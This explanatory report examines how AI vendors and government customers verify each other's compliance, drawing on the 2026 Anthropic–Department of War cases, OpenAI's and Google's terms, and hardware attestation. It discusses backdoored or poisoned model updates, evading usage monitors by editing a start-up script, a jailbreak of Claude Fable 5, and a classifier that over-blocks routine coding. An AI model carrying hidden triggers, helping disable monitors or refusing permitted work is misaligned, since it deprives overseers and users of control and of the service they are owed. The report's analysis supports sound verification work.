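# Two-way verification between AI vendors and government customers

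## What each side wants to confirm, and who controls what

Two-way verification refers to methods that let an AI company and a government running its model each check that the other is keeping to their agreement. The vendor is the company that trained the model and owns it. The sovereign customer is the government body, such as a ministry, an army or an intelligence service, that runs the model under its own authority and law. These customers often want the model on a network that outsiders, including the vendor, cannot reach, because they feed it secret material.

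The vendor therefore cannot tell from its own offices whether the customer is keeping to the agreed uses. The customer wants to confirm that the model is still the one it accepted, with nothing hidden in it. Both concerns became public in 2026 in a lawsuit between Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense, now called the Department of War. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot directly see how the department uses Claude and has no technical means of enforcing its terms there. The order also quotes a memorandum in which the department warned of "hidden biases or backdoors" in the model. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

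Both questions matter even when everyone acts in good faith. A contractor can misread the terms, or a vendor can ship a faulty update, and the other party would want to know.

### The parts of a deployed model

A large language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. The weights and the model's architecture (the fixed plan of its calculations) together determine its responses. Running the model is called inference. During inference, the computer takes a user's text, called the prompt, and calculates an answer without changing the weights. Vendors guard the weights closely because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

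Besides the weights, a deployment includes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every user's request. The safety stack, a term from OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), covers the classifiers, filters and monitors that a vendor runs around a model. A classifier here is a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks the ones that look harmful. The usage policy is the vendor's written terms on what customers may and may not use the model for. Anthropic's terms for the Department of War, for instance, allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

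Most of these checks use tools from ordinary computer security. A hash is a short string computed from a file. It changes if any bit of the file changes, so two parties can check that they have the same file by comparing hashes instead of many gigabytes of data. To sign a file digitally, the vendor combines its hash with a number that only the vendor holds. Anyone with the matching public number can then confirm who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but a signature is not evidence that the file behaves well. An encryption key is the number that turns a scrambled file back into a readable one, so a customer without the key can store a vendor's weights on its own disks but not use them. An air gap is the absence of any network connection to the outside. Data crosses it only by a controlled transfer, such as a disk that staff scan and carry in by hand, so the gap stops both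 incoming commands and outgoing reports.

### Four forms of deployment

Who can check what depends first of all on where the model runs. The table gives the usual position for each form.

| Form | Who holds the weights | Who sees prompts | Who can install a change | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's public cloud | Vendor, or a cloud operator on its behalf | Vendor or cloud operator, under their retention rules | Vendor or cloud operator | Vendor or cloud operator |
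| Government cloud with vendor access | Cloud operator, in an isolated region | Customer, and the vendor as far as the contract allows | Vendor, at least for the safety stack | Vendor, cloud operator or customer |
| Air-gapped cloud | Customer's site, on the cloud company's platform | Customer and whoever staffs the platform | Whoever brings the update across the gap, if the customer lets it in | Customer or its platform staff |
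| Customer's own machines | Customer, in readable or encrypted form | Customer | Customer, from versions the vendor supplies | Customer; also whoever controls the decryption key, at the next start |

In the public cloud, who can see a customer's prompts can depend on the model and the date. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers many vendors' models through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* says that the models run in accounts the vendors cannot enter and that Bedrock does not store prompts. But AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists exceptions. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days and its staff may read what classifiers flag, but it does not pass the retained material to the vendor. AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting, required by some models, that lets AWS share prompts with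 model vendors.

How much the vendor sees also depends on the contract and the set-up, not on the label "government cloud". For its US government regions, which American citizens operate on American soil, AWS says that neither its own operators nor the model vendors can access prompts, answers or weights during inference. OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War is also for a cloud deployment, but OpenAI runs and updates the safety stack itself and has security-cleared staff involved.

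Air-gapped clouds put the whole platform on the customer's premises. Google sells one that it describes as built "to remain disconnected in perpetuity", and offers its closed Gemini models on the same product line. The customer hosts and controls the machines. In its documentation, Google divides the work among an infrastructure operator, a platform administrator and an application operator, but notes that every organisation assigns these roles differently. If a contractor is the infrastructure operator, outsiders have physical access to the hardware despite the air gap.

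When a model runs on the customer's own machines, the vendor's control depends on whether the weights are open or closed. A vendor that publishes its weights for download gives up technical control altogether. theCUBE Research describes a product that the software company Palantir and the chip maker NVIDIA launched in June 2026, which runs NVIDIA's open Nemotron models on isolated hardware; agencies train the models further on their own data and keep the resulting weights. For closed models, NVIDIA has a design in which the weights arrive encrypted. The decryption key is released only after the machine has proved what software it has loaded (attestation), and only into memory that the machine's operator is meant to be unable to read (a trusted execution environment). The vendor keeps control of the weights, while the customer decides which prompts go in, where the answers go and what the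 logs retain. NVIDIA sells the chips for this and presents it as protection for both parties. Its *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists among the design's limits that whoever operates the machines can still stop the model or refuse to run it, which is probably an advantage for a government customer.

### How the model's behaviour can change

The weights change only when the vendor replaces the model with a newly trained version. At least in Anthropic's case, the new file replaces the old one entirely, because nobody can patch a Claude model like ordinary software, according to the court order. A replacement could alter behaviour anywhere, in ways that release notes would not capture. It is also the easiest change to notice, because the new file has a different hash.

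The other parts of a deployed AI system can change while the model's weights stay identical. Someone with access to the system prompt can add a line that makes the model more or less cautious. Settings control how random its answers are, how long it may reason, and which tools it may call. Routing determines which model receives a request, and classifiers determine whether the request gets through.

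Anthropic changed a classifier in June 2026, under pressure from the US government, after researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8. Someone fixing software would notice the change in what "the model" does, but a customer who compared only the hash of the weights would miss this kind of change.

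The last possibility is that the service goes away. In its memorandum, the Department of War warned that Anthropic might disable the model or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation, and that the model might "drift", or gradually decline as new data comes in. The court found the technical facts undisputed: weights in place do not change by themselves, and Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the department has it. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company made the same argument to a federal appeals court in April and denied having any "kill switch". By then the government had shifted its argument to model updates. On 24 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memorandum, submitted a declaration that no longer mentioned a shut-off and discussed only the risk in those updates. In later filings, the government argued that Anthropic might hand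 over a new version that it had already poisoned.

That shift splits the customer's question in two. The first question is whether the model is still the one the customer accepted. Comparing hashes can answer this for the weights and any other files the parties think to include. The second is whether the accepted model had something hidden in it from the start, which is much harder to answer because there is no clean original to compare it with.

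### How use can depart from the terms

For the vendor, the most obvious breach is use for a forbidden purpose, which may also be the hardest to recognise. A request to summarise ten thousand messages looks the same whether foreign officers or the government's own citizens wrote them. The information needed to tell the difference is often in a case file or someone's orders, not in the prompt. OpenAI's contract makes a breach even harder to recognise because it says the system shall not be "intentionally" used for domestic surveillance of Americans, and a log of what someone typed is at best indirect evidence of what they intended.

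Unapproved users are, in principle, simpler to detect. OpenAI's agreement does not extend to the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, without a new contract, so the user's identity alone could show a breach, provided that someone knows it. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, even on its ordinary commercial service. On a closed government network, the vendor would depend on the customer's own login records.

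Vendors also worry that someone will remove a safeguard without their knowledge. An administrator with full control of a machine may be able to turn off a monitor or replace the system prompt, and someone who holds readable weights can train the model further until it refuses less. They may have a legitimate reason, since filters built for the public get in the way of some government work. According to the court order, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, had prompts refused because it was using the commercial version of Claude. Once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to fix it.

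A copied model is worse than the other breaches because it lasts. A forbidden request happens once, but a copy of the weights can run anywhere, for anyone, outside the original's monitoring. Checks on the approved machine would still pass because nothing would be wrong there. NVIDIA calls theft of the weights by the infrastructure owner the biggest risk for model vendors.

### The third parties

Other companies are usually involved besides the vendor and the customer. A cloud operator often runs the machines and can suspend the service; AWS reserves the right to do so when a customer breaks the terms or does not answer its questions. An integrator, a firm such as Palantir that builds a working product around the model, may stand between the two both legally and technically. Claude reached the Department of War through partner platforms, and it was these partners that had agreed to Anthropic's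 usage policy. The chip maker matters because evidence about what a machine is running originates in its hardware, and in NVIDIA's design, checking that evidence may involve an online service run by NVIDIA or Intel. Each of these companies also has its own reasons for distrust. NVIDIA points out that an infrastructure operator cannot assume a vendor's software is harmless to the machines it runs on.

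For a foreign customer, the third party that matters most is the vendor's home government. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the order came from the Commerce Department under its export control powers. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone that evening. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counts 18 days of worldwide outage, although some American organisations got Mythos 5 back a few days before the end. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts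 restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, notes that another vendor, OpenAI, was asked to limit a new model to vetted partners.

Allied governments recognized this and, at the G7 summit that month, discussed a circle of "trusted partners" with assured access to advanced models, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian vendor Cohere, wanted stronger terms. In *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders' choice*, Gomez (2026) argued that a sovereign customer must decide when updates happen, block all remote access, and be able to keep operating if an outside service disappears. Cohere sells models on those terms, so the argument suits its business, but the tests are sound, and the June order would have disrupted any customer who failed the last one. A remote shutdown could not have reached a copy already running behind an air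 gap in another country, though its owner might still have lost the next version, the vendor's support and the supply of chips. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* concludes that the big American companies' sovereignty products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on them.

### Why checking is hard to separate from control

Most of the obvious checks require access that can usually be used for more than checking. OpenAI says its cloud deployment lets it independently verify that the department respects its red lines, partly by "running and updating classifiers." A vendor that can update a classifier to detect a forbidden use can also update it to block a permitted one, as the Fable 5 episode showed on a small scale and without ill will. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations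 based on contract terms alone. The complaint would be better founded against a vendor that held a live technical control.

Each side's checks would expose the other's secrets. The vendor would want to read prompts to judge whether a use is forbidden, but on a classified network those prompts are state secrets. The customer would want the readable weights so that it could search for hidden behaviour as thoroughly as possible. Those weights are the vendor's most valuable property, and no one can take them back once they are copied. Refusing all access protects both sides' secrets but leaves them with little beyond the contract. OpenAI names termination as its remedy for a breach, but a vendor can use that remedy only if it learns of the breach.

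At least technically, a system can monitor how a model is used without being able to interfere. The version of Claude that the Department of War uses, for example, has a monitor that assigns risk scores to prompts but cannot block them or affect the model in any way. Anthropic cannot read the scores.

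## How classified deployments are checked today

Most of what outsiders know about checks on classified AI became public in 2026 and concerns three American vendors. Court papers from Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War contain a fairly detailed account of one deployment. OpenAI published parts of its contract with the department, and journalists reported some of Google's terms. The court papers deserve the most weight because Anthropic's officers signed statements that the government had the opportunity and a motive to contradict, whereas OpenAI chose which clauses to publish.

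### What the court papers show about Claude Gov

The department has used Claude Gov, a family of models that Anthropic makes for national security users, since March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a defence security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. In June 2025, Claude also obtained the highest cloud security certification for unclassified and controlled unclassified data. The clearance means that the government trusts the company with secrets, and the certification covers hosting data below the classified level, so neither is evidence of how the model behaves.

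Before each new Claude model goes into operational use, the department and the cloud companies that host it run security tests and their own evaluations. Testers write prompts that imitate real tasks, including the department's intended uses, and compare the model's answers with a baseline and with human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise this testing, but it responds to feedback and requests. The department then decides whether and when to install the model. The court's account does not include the pass marks or the number of prompts. These tests can show that a model refuses too much or makes mistakes on the tasks tried, but they could miss behaviour that appears only after an unusual trigger.

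The department has also checked the software it already had for problems. In the declaration of 24 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael referred to an audit for malicious or accidental intrusions. By August the government had not claimed that the audit found anything.

Anthropic sees much less of the deployment. The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: training that shapes what the model will do, live safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity, and the usage policy. On Claude Gov, the only live safeguard is the monitor, whose risk scores Anthropic cannot read, and the court order does not identify anyone who does. If nobody reads them, the monitor prevents nothing, though the scores might still help someone investigate a breach later. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Training is therefore the only layer through which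 Anthropic can influence what happens on the classified network, and only before delivery.

These facts come mainly from declarations by two Anthropic officers, its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. No neutral engineer inspected the machines for the court, and "undisputed" in a lawsuit means that the other side did not contest a statement. Still, the department's silence is good evidence on the narrow point of remote access, because the department controls the systems and could have shown the judge a remote connection if one existed. Its lawyers also relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing for their own argument.

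A vendor in Anthropic's position cannot see the prompts, so it learns about particular uses from partners or the press. In one case, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's account of the later appeal ruling, cites media reports in the court record that identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection to the use. Michael still listed the executive's question among the things that raised Anthropic's risk level.

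A second episode concerns exceptions to Anthropic's red lines, the uses it ruled out. Michael's memorandum accused Anthropic of wanting an "approval role" in operational decisions. In court, Michael said this referred to a meeting on 4 December 2025. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said at the meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. But the call deserves attention as a form of checking, because Anthropic would have learned about exactly the uses it worried about most without any access to the network. A commander would have had to wait for a private company's answer, which the department understandably disliked.

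### From a remote switch to a poisoned update

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the department wanted Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" language in all its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to agree. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of national security systems.

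The government quickly retreated from its claim that Anthropic could shut Claude off remotely. On 17 March Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation, but dropped the point a week later. By the summer the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They said the department was worried that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to suit its own moral and policy judgments.

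The court took the change of argument as a sign that the government had found its reasons after the decision, which may well be right about the motive. But the second argument is much better than the first on the engineering. Anthropic had no remote access, but it does train every new version, and nobody outside the company watches all of that work. The weakness of the second argument is that it applies to every vendor. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only thing that set Anthropic apart was whether the department trusted it.

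### The California ruling

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Much of the order concerns free speech and fair procedure. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, without first giving the company a chance to answer. Her findings on the designation itself are more relevant to verification.

Lin accepted that a future model might contain something hidden. But the department did not deny that it decides when to install a new model, so there was no emergency. It also offered no evidence that its existing tests would miss a vulnerability that Anthropic had introduced. The law required Hegseth to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but the record contained only bare statements to that effect, with no explanation of why better testing, delaying updates or ending the contract in the ordinary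 way would not be enough. Michael provided the risk assessment while he was negotiating with Anthropic, although the department's rules assign that assessment to its intelligence under secretary.

The government's conduct weakened its case. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, according to news reports that the court cited, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model, which they probably would not have done if they feared a poisoned model.

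The best reply for the government is that a customer can have a problem without suspecting sabotage. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the government, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty when a vendor of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. On the tests, the department had to show that they were inadequate and brought no evidence. That settles the lawsuit, but Lin did not find that the tests would catch a capable vendor that set out to hide something.

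### The contrary ruling in Washington

Hegseth had used two laws at once. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its brief to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit that the designation challenged there rests on a different statute from the one at issue in California. Congress passed that statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, in 2018 and sent challenges to it straight to the D.C. Circuit. The wording of the two laws differs in two places, and the outcome depended on those differences.

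| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose acts count as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest verb in the definition | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |

On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's supply-risk designation while the case ran. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning, which weighed a contained financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the department obtains AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that at the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools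 and a lack of trust in the vendor might be enough to justify the designation.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. The opinion starts from Anthropic's open acknowledgment that it trains restrictions into Claude. Those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the operation abroad had then left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority found this ample support for the designation.

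The majority had to read the statute's verbs as requiring no bad motive in order to apply it to these facts. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical commentary by a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in the case, describes that reading. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. Under those definitions, a vendor that trains its model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating the product so as to deny a function. The test, as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The court also said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's noble intentions.

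Anthropic's lack of a kill switch made no difference to the majority. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the department cannot run systems "trapped in amber". The judges also accepted that Hegseth could cut ties with the company instead of examining every possible use of Claude by every contractor, which would have been slow, expensive and uncertain.

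This argument is stronger than the one in the government's own memorandum, and the way Anthropic trains its models supports it. A customer can read a usage policy line by line and ask the vendor to remove a filter, but it can't do the same with a disposition in the weights. Kaplan told the court that Anthropic trains Claude on a set of principles, such as balancing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. No list exists of every request that these principles will lead the model to refuse. The department can test the tasks it expects, but war produces unexpected ones, and a refusal at the wrong moment does the same damage whatever the vendor's motive.

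On free speech, the majority disagreed with Lin about what caused the department to act. In the passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the majority noted that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and that the department kept doing business with it through 2024 and 2025, awarding it a contract worth up to $200 million. The department acted only when Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" term. The two courts looked at much the same dates. Lin noted that the punishment came a day after Amodei's public statement, but Katsas noted that this statement was also the final refusal of a contract term.

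Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute and so did not reach the constitutional question. The statute lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so Henderson read the word as covering deliberate subversion by deception. She concluded that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever vendor replaces Anthropic must accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

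The dissent has the stronger argument about incentives. A customer must know about a restriction to test for it, allow for it in planning, or buy from another vendor because of it. If vendors face the same sanction for announcing a restriction as for hiding one, they have less reason to announce it. And if they stop being open about restrictions, testing gets harder because testers no longer know what to look for.

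The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, so the two rulings can stand side by side. Both courts also accepted the central fact that the department decides when a new model is installed. Lin saw this as a protection, because a customer that can refuse an update has time to examine it. Katsas saw a customer that must either take what the vendor has trained or fall behind. Both descriptions are accurate, and the choice between them depends on how fast the models improve. Comparing hashes and testing for hidden behaviour can reduce the fear of a secret change, but they cannot address a refusal the vendor has openly announced, which was enough for the majority.

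Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority has given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that an American company now gets less procedural protection than an alleged foreign terrorist organisation. The petition was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Washington designation remains in force.

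### OpenAI's agreement with the department

On 27 February, the day of the orders against Anthropic, OpenAI reached an agreement with the department for classified work. OpenAI published an account of the agreement the next day and expanded that account on 2 March. It lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Anthropic has the first two as well, but the big difference is how OpenAI plans to enforce them.

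OpenAI supplies its models only through a cloud, not on "edge" devices (computers in the field, such as those on a drone). It keeps full discretion over the safety stack, and says this lets it verify the red lines independently. Its cleared engineers work alongside the government's people, and its cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". It has also said it will not supply a version without safety training.

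OpenAI argues that a usage policy alone is too weak. It wrote that other labs had reduced or removed technical safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on terms of use. The California record largely supports this claim for Claude Gov. OpenAI also gave political reasons. It thought the military needed strong models, and it hoped to calm relations between the department and the labs. It says it asked the department to offer the same terms to every lab and opposed the designation of Anthropic.

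The harshest criticism came from Amodei, who wrote in an internal memo on 27 February, which the press later published, that OpenAI's safety layer was "safety theater" and that much of the messaging about it was lies. Amodei was writing to employees about a rival within hours of losing the government's business, so the memo is weak evidence by itself. The published clauses give stronger grounds for doubt.

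OpenAI's stated rule is that its technology may not direct autonomous weapons. The contract clause meant to secure this rule is narrower. It forbids the system to direct such weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it does not apply where none of these requires it. OpenAI relies on the deployment architecture to fill the gap. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would have to carry the model on board, which the agreement does not allow. This argument holds for a weapon that has lost its data link. But a weapon with a working link could in principle send images to a data centre and receive instructions back, and OpenAI would then depend on its classifiers to detect this use.

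A similar gap exists for surveillance. OpenAI's clauses rely on existing law, and the 2 March update added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with data the government buys from commercial sources. This is an improvement, because buying data had been an obvious way around the rule. But Anthropic had refused to rely on existing law because it believed AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated. OpenAI's contract also requires a defined foreign intelligence purpose, which a classifier can seldom determine from a prompt.

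OpenAI also says its contract ties the limits to surveillance and weapons law as it stands today, so later changes in the law would not loosen them. The clauses it published give a date only for the directive on autonomous weapons. They cite the other laws by name alone, and the general permission covers all lawful purposes "consistent with applicable law", which could mean the law at the time of use.

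OpenAI has not given the details needed to judge whether its verification is independent. It has not publicly named the cloud operator or said whether the classifiers' results ever leave the classified network. Nor has it said whether cleared staff can read prompts freely or only those the customer shows them. Cleared staff are probably the best part of the arrangement, because a person who understands the project can supply context that a classifier lacks. But the engineers must help the government use the system as well as check how it is used. Both they and the researchers must also keep the government's secrets, so someone who spots a breach may not be free to describe it to colleagues who lack a clearance.

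The most important omission for the customer is that OpenAI's text contains nothing about whether the department is notified of classifier updates or can review them, test them first or reject them. The unpublished parts of the contract may well cover this, but the published part leaves updates entirely to OpenAI's discretion. Each new Claude model has to pass the department's tests before it can affect an operation, whereas an updated OpenAI classifier could start blocking requests as soon as it goes live. Three days after agreeing to OpenAI's terms, the department warned that Anthropic might change its model's behaviour mid-operation. Anthropic could not do that, but by OpenAI's own account, OpenAI can do something very similar.

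The Washington ruling makes this more awkward. If a supply chain risk depends on what a vendor does and not on its motives, a company that controls live filters seems to fit the definition at least as well as one that only trains its models before delivery. A designation also requires the Secretary to find that excluding the vendor is necessary, which is unlikely when the Secretary has just signed the contract. But that protection is political and could disappear the next time the vendor and the government disagree.

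### Google's reported terms

Google also agreed to supply models for classified work, and press accounts describe terms closer to what the department had demanded of Anthropic. Google is to help the government adjust the filters around the model on request, and it has no right to veto lawful government decisions.

Under Google's arrangement, unlike OpenAI's, the customer decides how strict the filters should be and the vendor supplies the expertise. This removes the danger of a surprise block, at least from the filters. Google also learns a little, because when it helps loosen a filter, it knows that someone wanted it looser. It can't do much with that knowledge under terms that exclude a veto, and it would no longer learn even that if the government's own technicians took over the adjustments. Controlling the filters also wouldn't show the government what Google had trained into the weights,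 so the department still needs the kind of acceptance test it runs on Claude.

### Termination as a remedy

All these arrangements ultimately depend on the right to end the contract, which is the remedy OpenAI names for a breach. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted one. Lin pointed out that ordinary procurement law already allowed the department to remove Claude from its systems, with Anthropic's cooperation, and choose any vendor it liked.

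The events of February showed how differently this right works for the two parties. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth threatened both to exclude Anthropic and to invoke the Defense Production Act, under which the government might compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Three days later he ordered Anthropic out of the supply chain and, in the same statement, directed it to continue its services for up to six months. A vendor that ends a contract with its own government over a breach therefore cannot count on being allowed to stop supplying it.

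The effect of a vendor's withdrawal also depends on where the model runs. If OpenAI withdrew from a cloud service whose safety stack it operates, the department would probably notice at once. If Anthropic terminated its contract for Claude, further use would be a breach, but the installed model would keep answering until the department removed it, and Anthropic could not see whether it had. The vendor's practical leverage in that case is that it can withhold the next version, which matters most while models are improving quickly.

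Leaving is hard for the customer too. The department had just called Anthropic's products an urgent danger, yet its chief information officer's order allowed 180 days to remove them, presumably because too many systems relied on them to move faster. One of Anthropic's partners, which had a contract with the company worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. A government that wants termination to be a credible threat has to keep a second model tested and ready, and pay for it even when there is no dispute.

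### Deployments outside the United States

Other governments have bought similar systems but published much less about them. In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with the French vendor Mistral, whose models are to run on infrastructure that France controls. NATO's communications agency, Britain's Ministry of Defence and the German armed forces' IT company, BWI, all chose isolated cloud platforms from Google in 2025. Abu Dhabi signed with Microsoft and the Emirati company Core42 for a sovereign cloud, but for public administration rather than military secrets.

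These governments and their suppliers have published mostly announcements rather than contracts. The announcements cover where the machines are located and who controls the data. They do not cover how a customer approves a new model, whether it may examine a model before installing it, or whether the vendor has any right to audit use. The contracts may contain such terms, but defence ministries rarely publish them and no court has yet ordered the release of any, so outsiders cannot compare them with the American contracts.

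France's choice of a domestic vendor solves one problem that the others have. An export order from Washington, like the one that took Anthropic's newest models offline in June, could not stop Mistral from delivering an update, though it might still affect the supply of American chips. But Mistral's weights are no easier to interpret because the vendor is French, so the French ministry still has to find out for itself what a new model will do. If Mistral has set limits on use, it also still has to find out whether the ministry follows them.

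### What each side can see and change

The three American arrangements differ most in who controls the model's behaviour after delivery. The entries for Claude Gov are based on court evidence, those for OpenAI on the company's own account, and those for Google on press reports.

| | Claude Gov | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the vendor can see | Feedback from the customer's tests; no prompts or risk scores | Enough to verify its red lines, by its own account; extent unpublished | At least the requests for help with filters |
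| What the vendor can change after delivery | Nothing in the installed model; it can offer a new one | The classifiers and the rest of the safety stack | Filters, when the government asks |
| What the customer can see | Its own use, and the results of its tests on each new model | Its own use; no published right to review classifier updates | Its own use; test rights unpublished |
| What the customer can change | Whether and when to install a new model | No published control over the safety stack | Filter settings, with Google's help |
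| Vendor staff on site | None in the court's account of the deployment | Cleared engineers, with safety researchers in the loop | Unpublished |

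## Attestation: how a machine proves what software it started

In the American deployments, most of what each side knows about the installed software comes from sworn declarations, contract terms and test results. Attestation adds evidence from the hardware, in the form of a signed statement of what software a machine has loaded. The signature depends on a key that even the machine's operator should be unable to copy. Attestation could let a vendor check that a government's machine still starts the agreed monitor, or let a government check that a contractor installed the version the government approved.

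### From a key in the chip to a verdict

At the factory, AMD burns secret values into each of its central processors (CPUs, the chips that run a server's general software), where no software is supposed to be able to read them. A small security processor on the same chip derives a signing key from these values and the version of the chip's firmware (its low-level control software), so the same chip has a different key for each firmware version (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, *AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026). AMD issues a certificate for each key, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine AMD chip with that firmware version.

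In a process called measured boot, a machine measures (hashes) each piece of its software before running it. A corrupted program could give a false hash of itself, so an earlier program has to hash it. A permanent program in the hardware hashes the first start-up program, which hashes the core of the operating system (the kernel), which can then hash the applications. Nothing runs earlier that could measure the permanent program, so everyone has to rely on the manufacturer's assurance about it.

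AMD applies the same idea to a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. The security processor hashes the starting contents as it loads them and combines the hashes into a single value called the launch digest.

To check the machine, a verifier sends it a fresh random number, called a nonce. The security processor puts the nonce in a 64-byte field of a report of about one kilobyte, and signs the report. The report also contains the launch digest, the firmware versions and settings such as whether debugging access is off. An old report would fail the check because it would contain the wrong number. The 64-byte field can also hold the hash of an encryption key created inside the virtual machine. Anyone who encrypts data with that key then knows that an impostor on the network cannot read it.

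The checking program follows the certificates from the chip's key up to AMD's root key, checks whether AMD has revoked any of them, and verifies the report's signature. It should keep its own copy of the root key, because an attacker on the network could substitute a false one. These steps show only that a genuine AMD chip signed the report. The program then checks that the launch digest matches the reference value, the digest the approved software should produce, and that the settings and firmware versions satisfy its rules. The machine passes only if every check succeeds.

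### One changed file

Suppose that both sides have approved a virtual machine, and an administrator later edits a start-up script so that the usage monitor no longer launches. The script is in the initial ramdisk, a bundle of files that the system needs while starting. The security processor updates a running digest as it loads each component:

new digest = hash (old digest, hash of the component, its place in memory and its permissions)

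The table simplifies the process and uses invented values of four characters. AMD's real digests have 96.

| Component, in loading order | Approved hash | Hash on this machine | Approved running digest | Running digest on this machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 7c1e | 7c1e | 41d0 | 41d0 |
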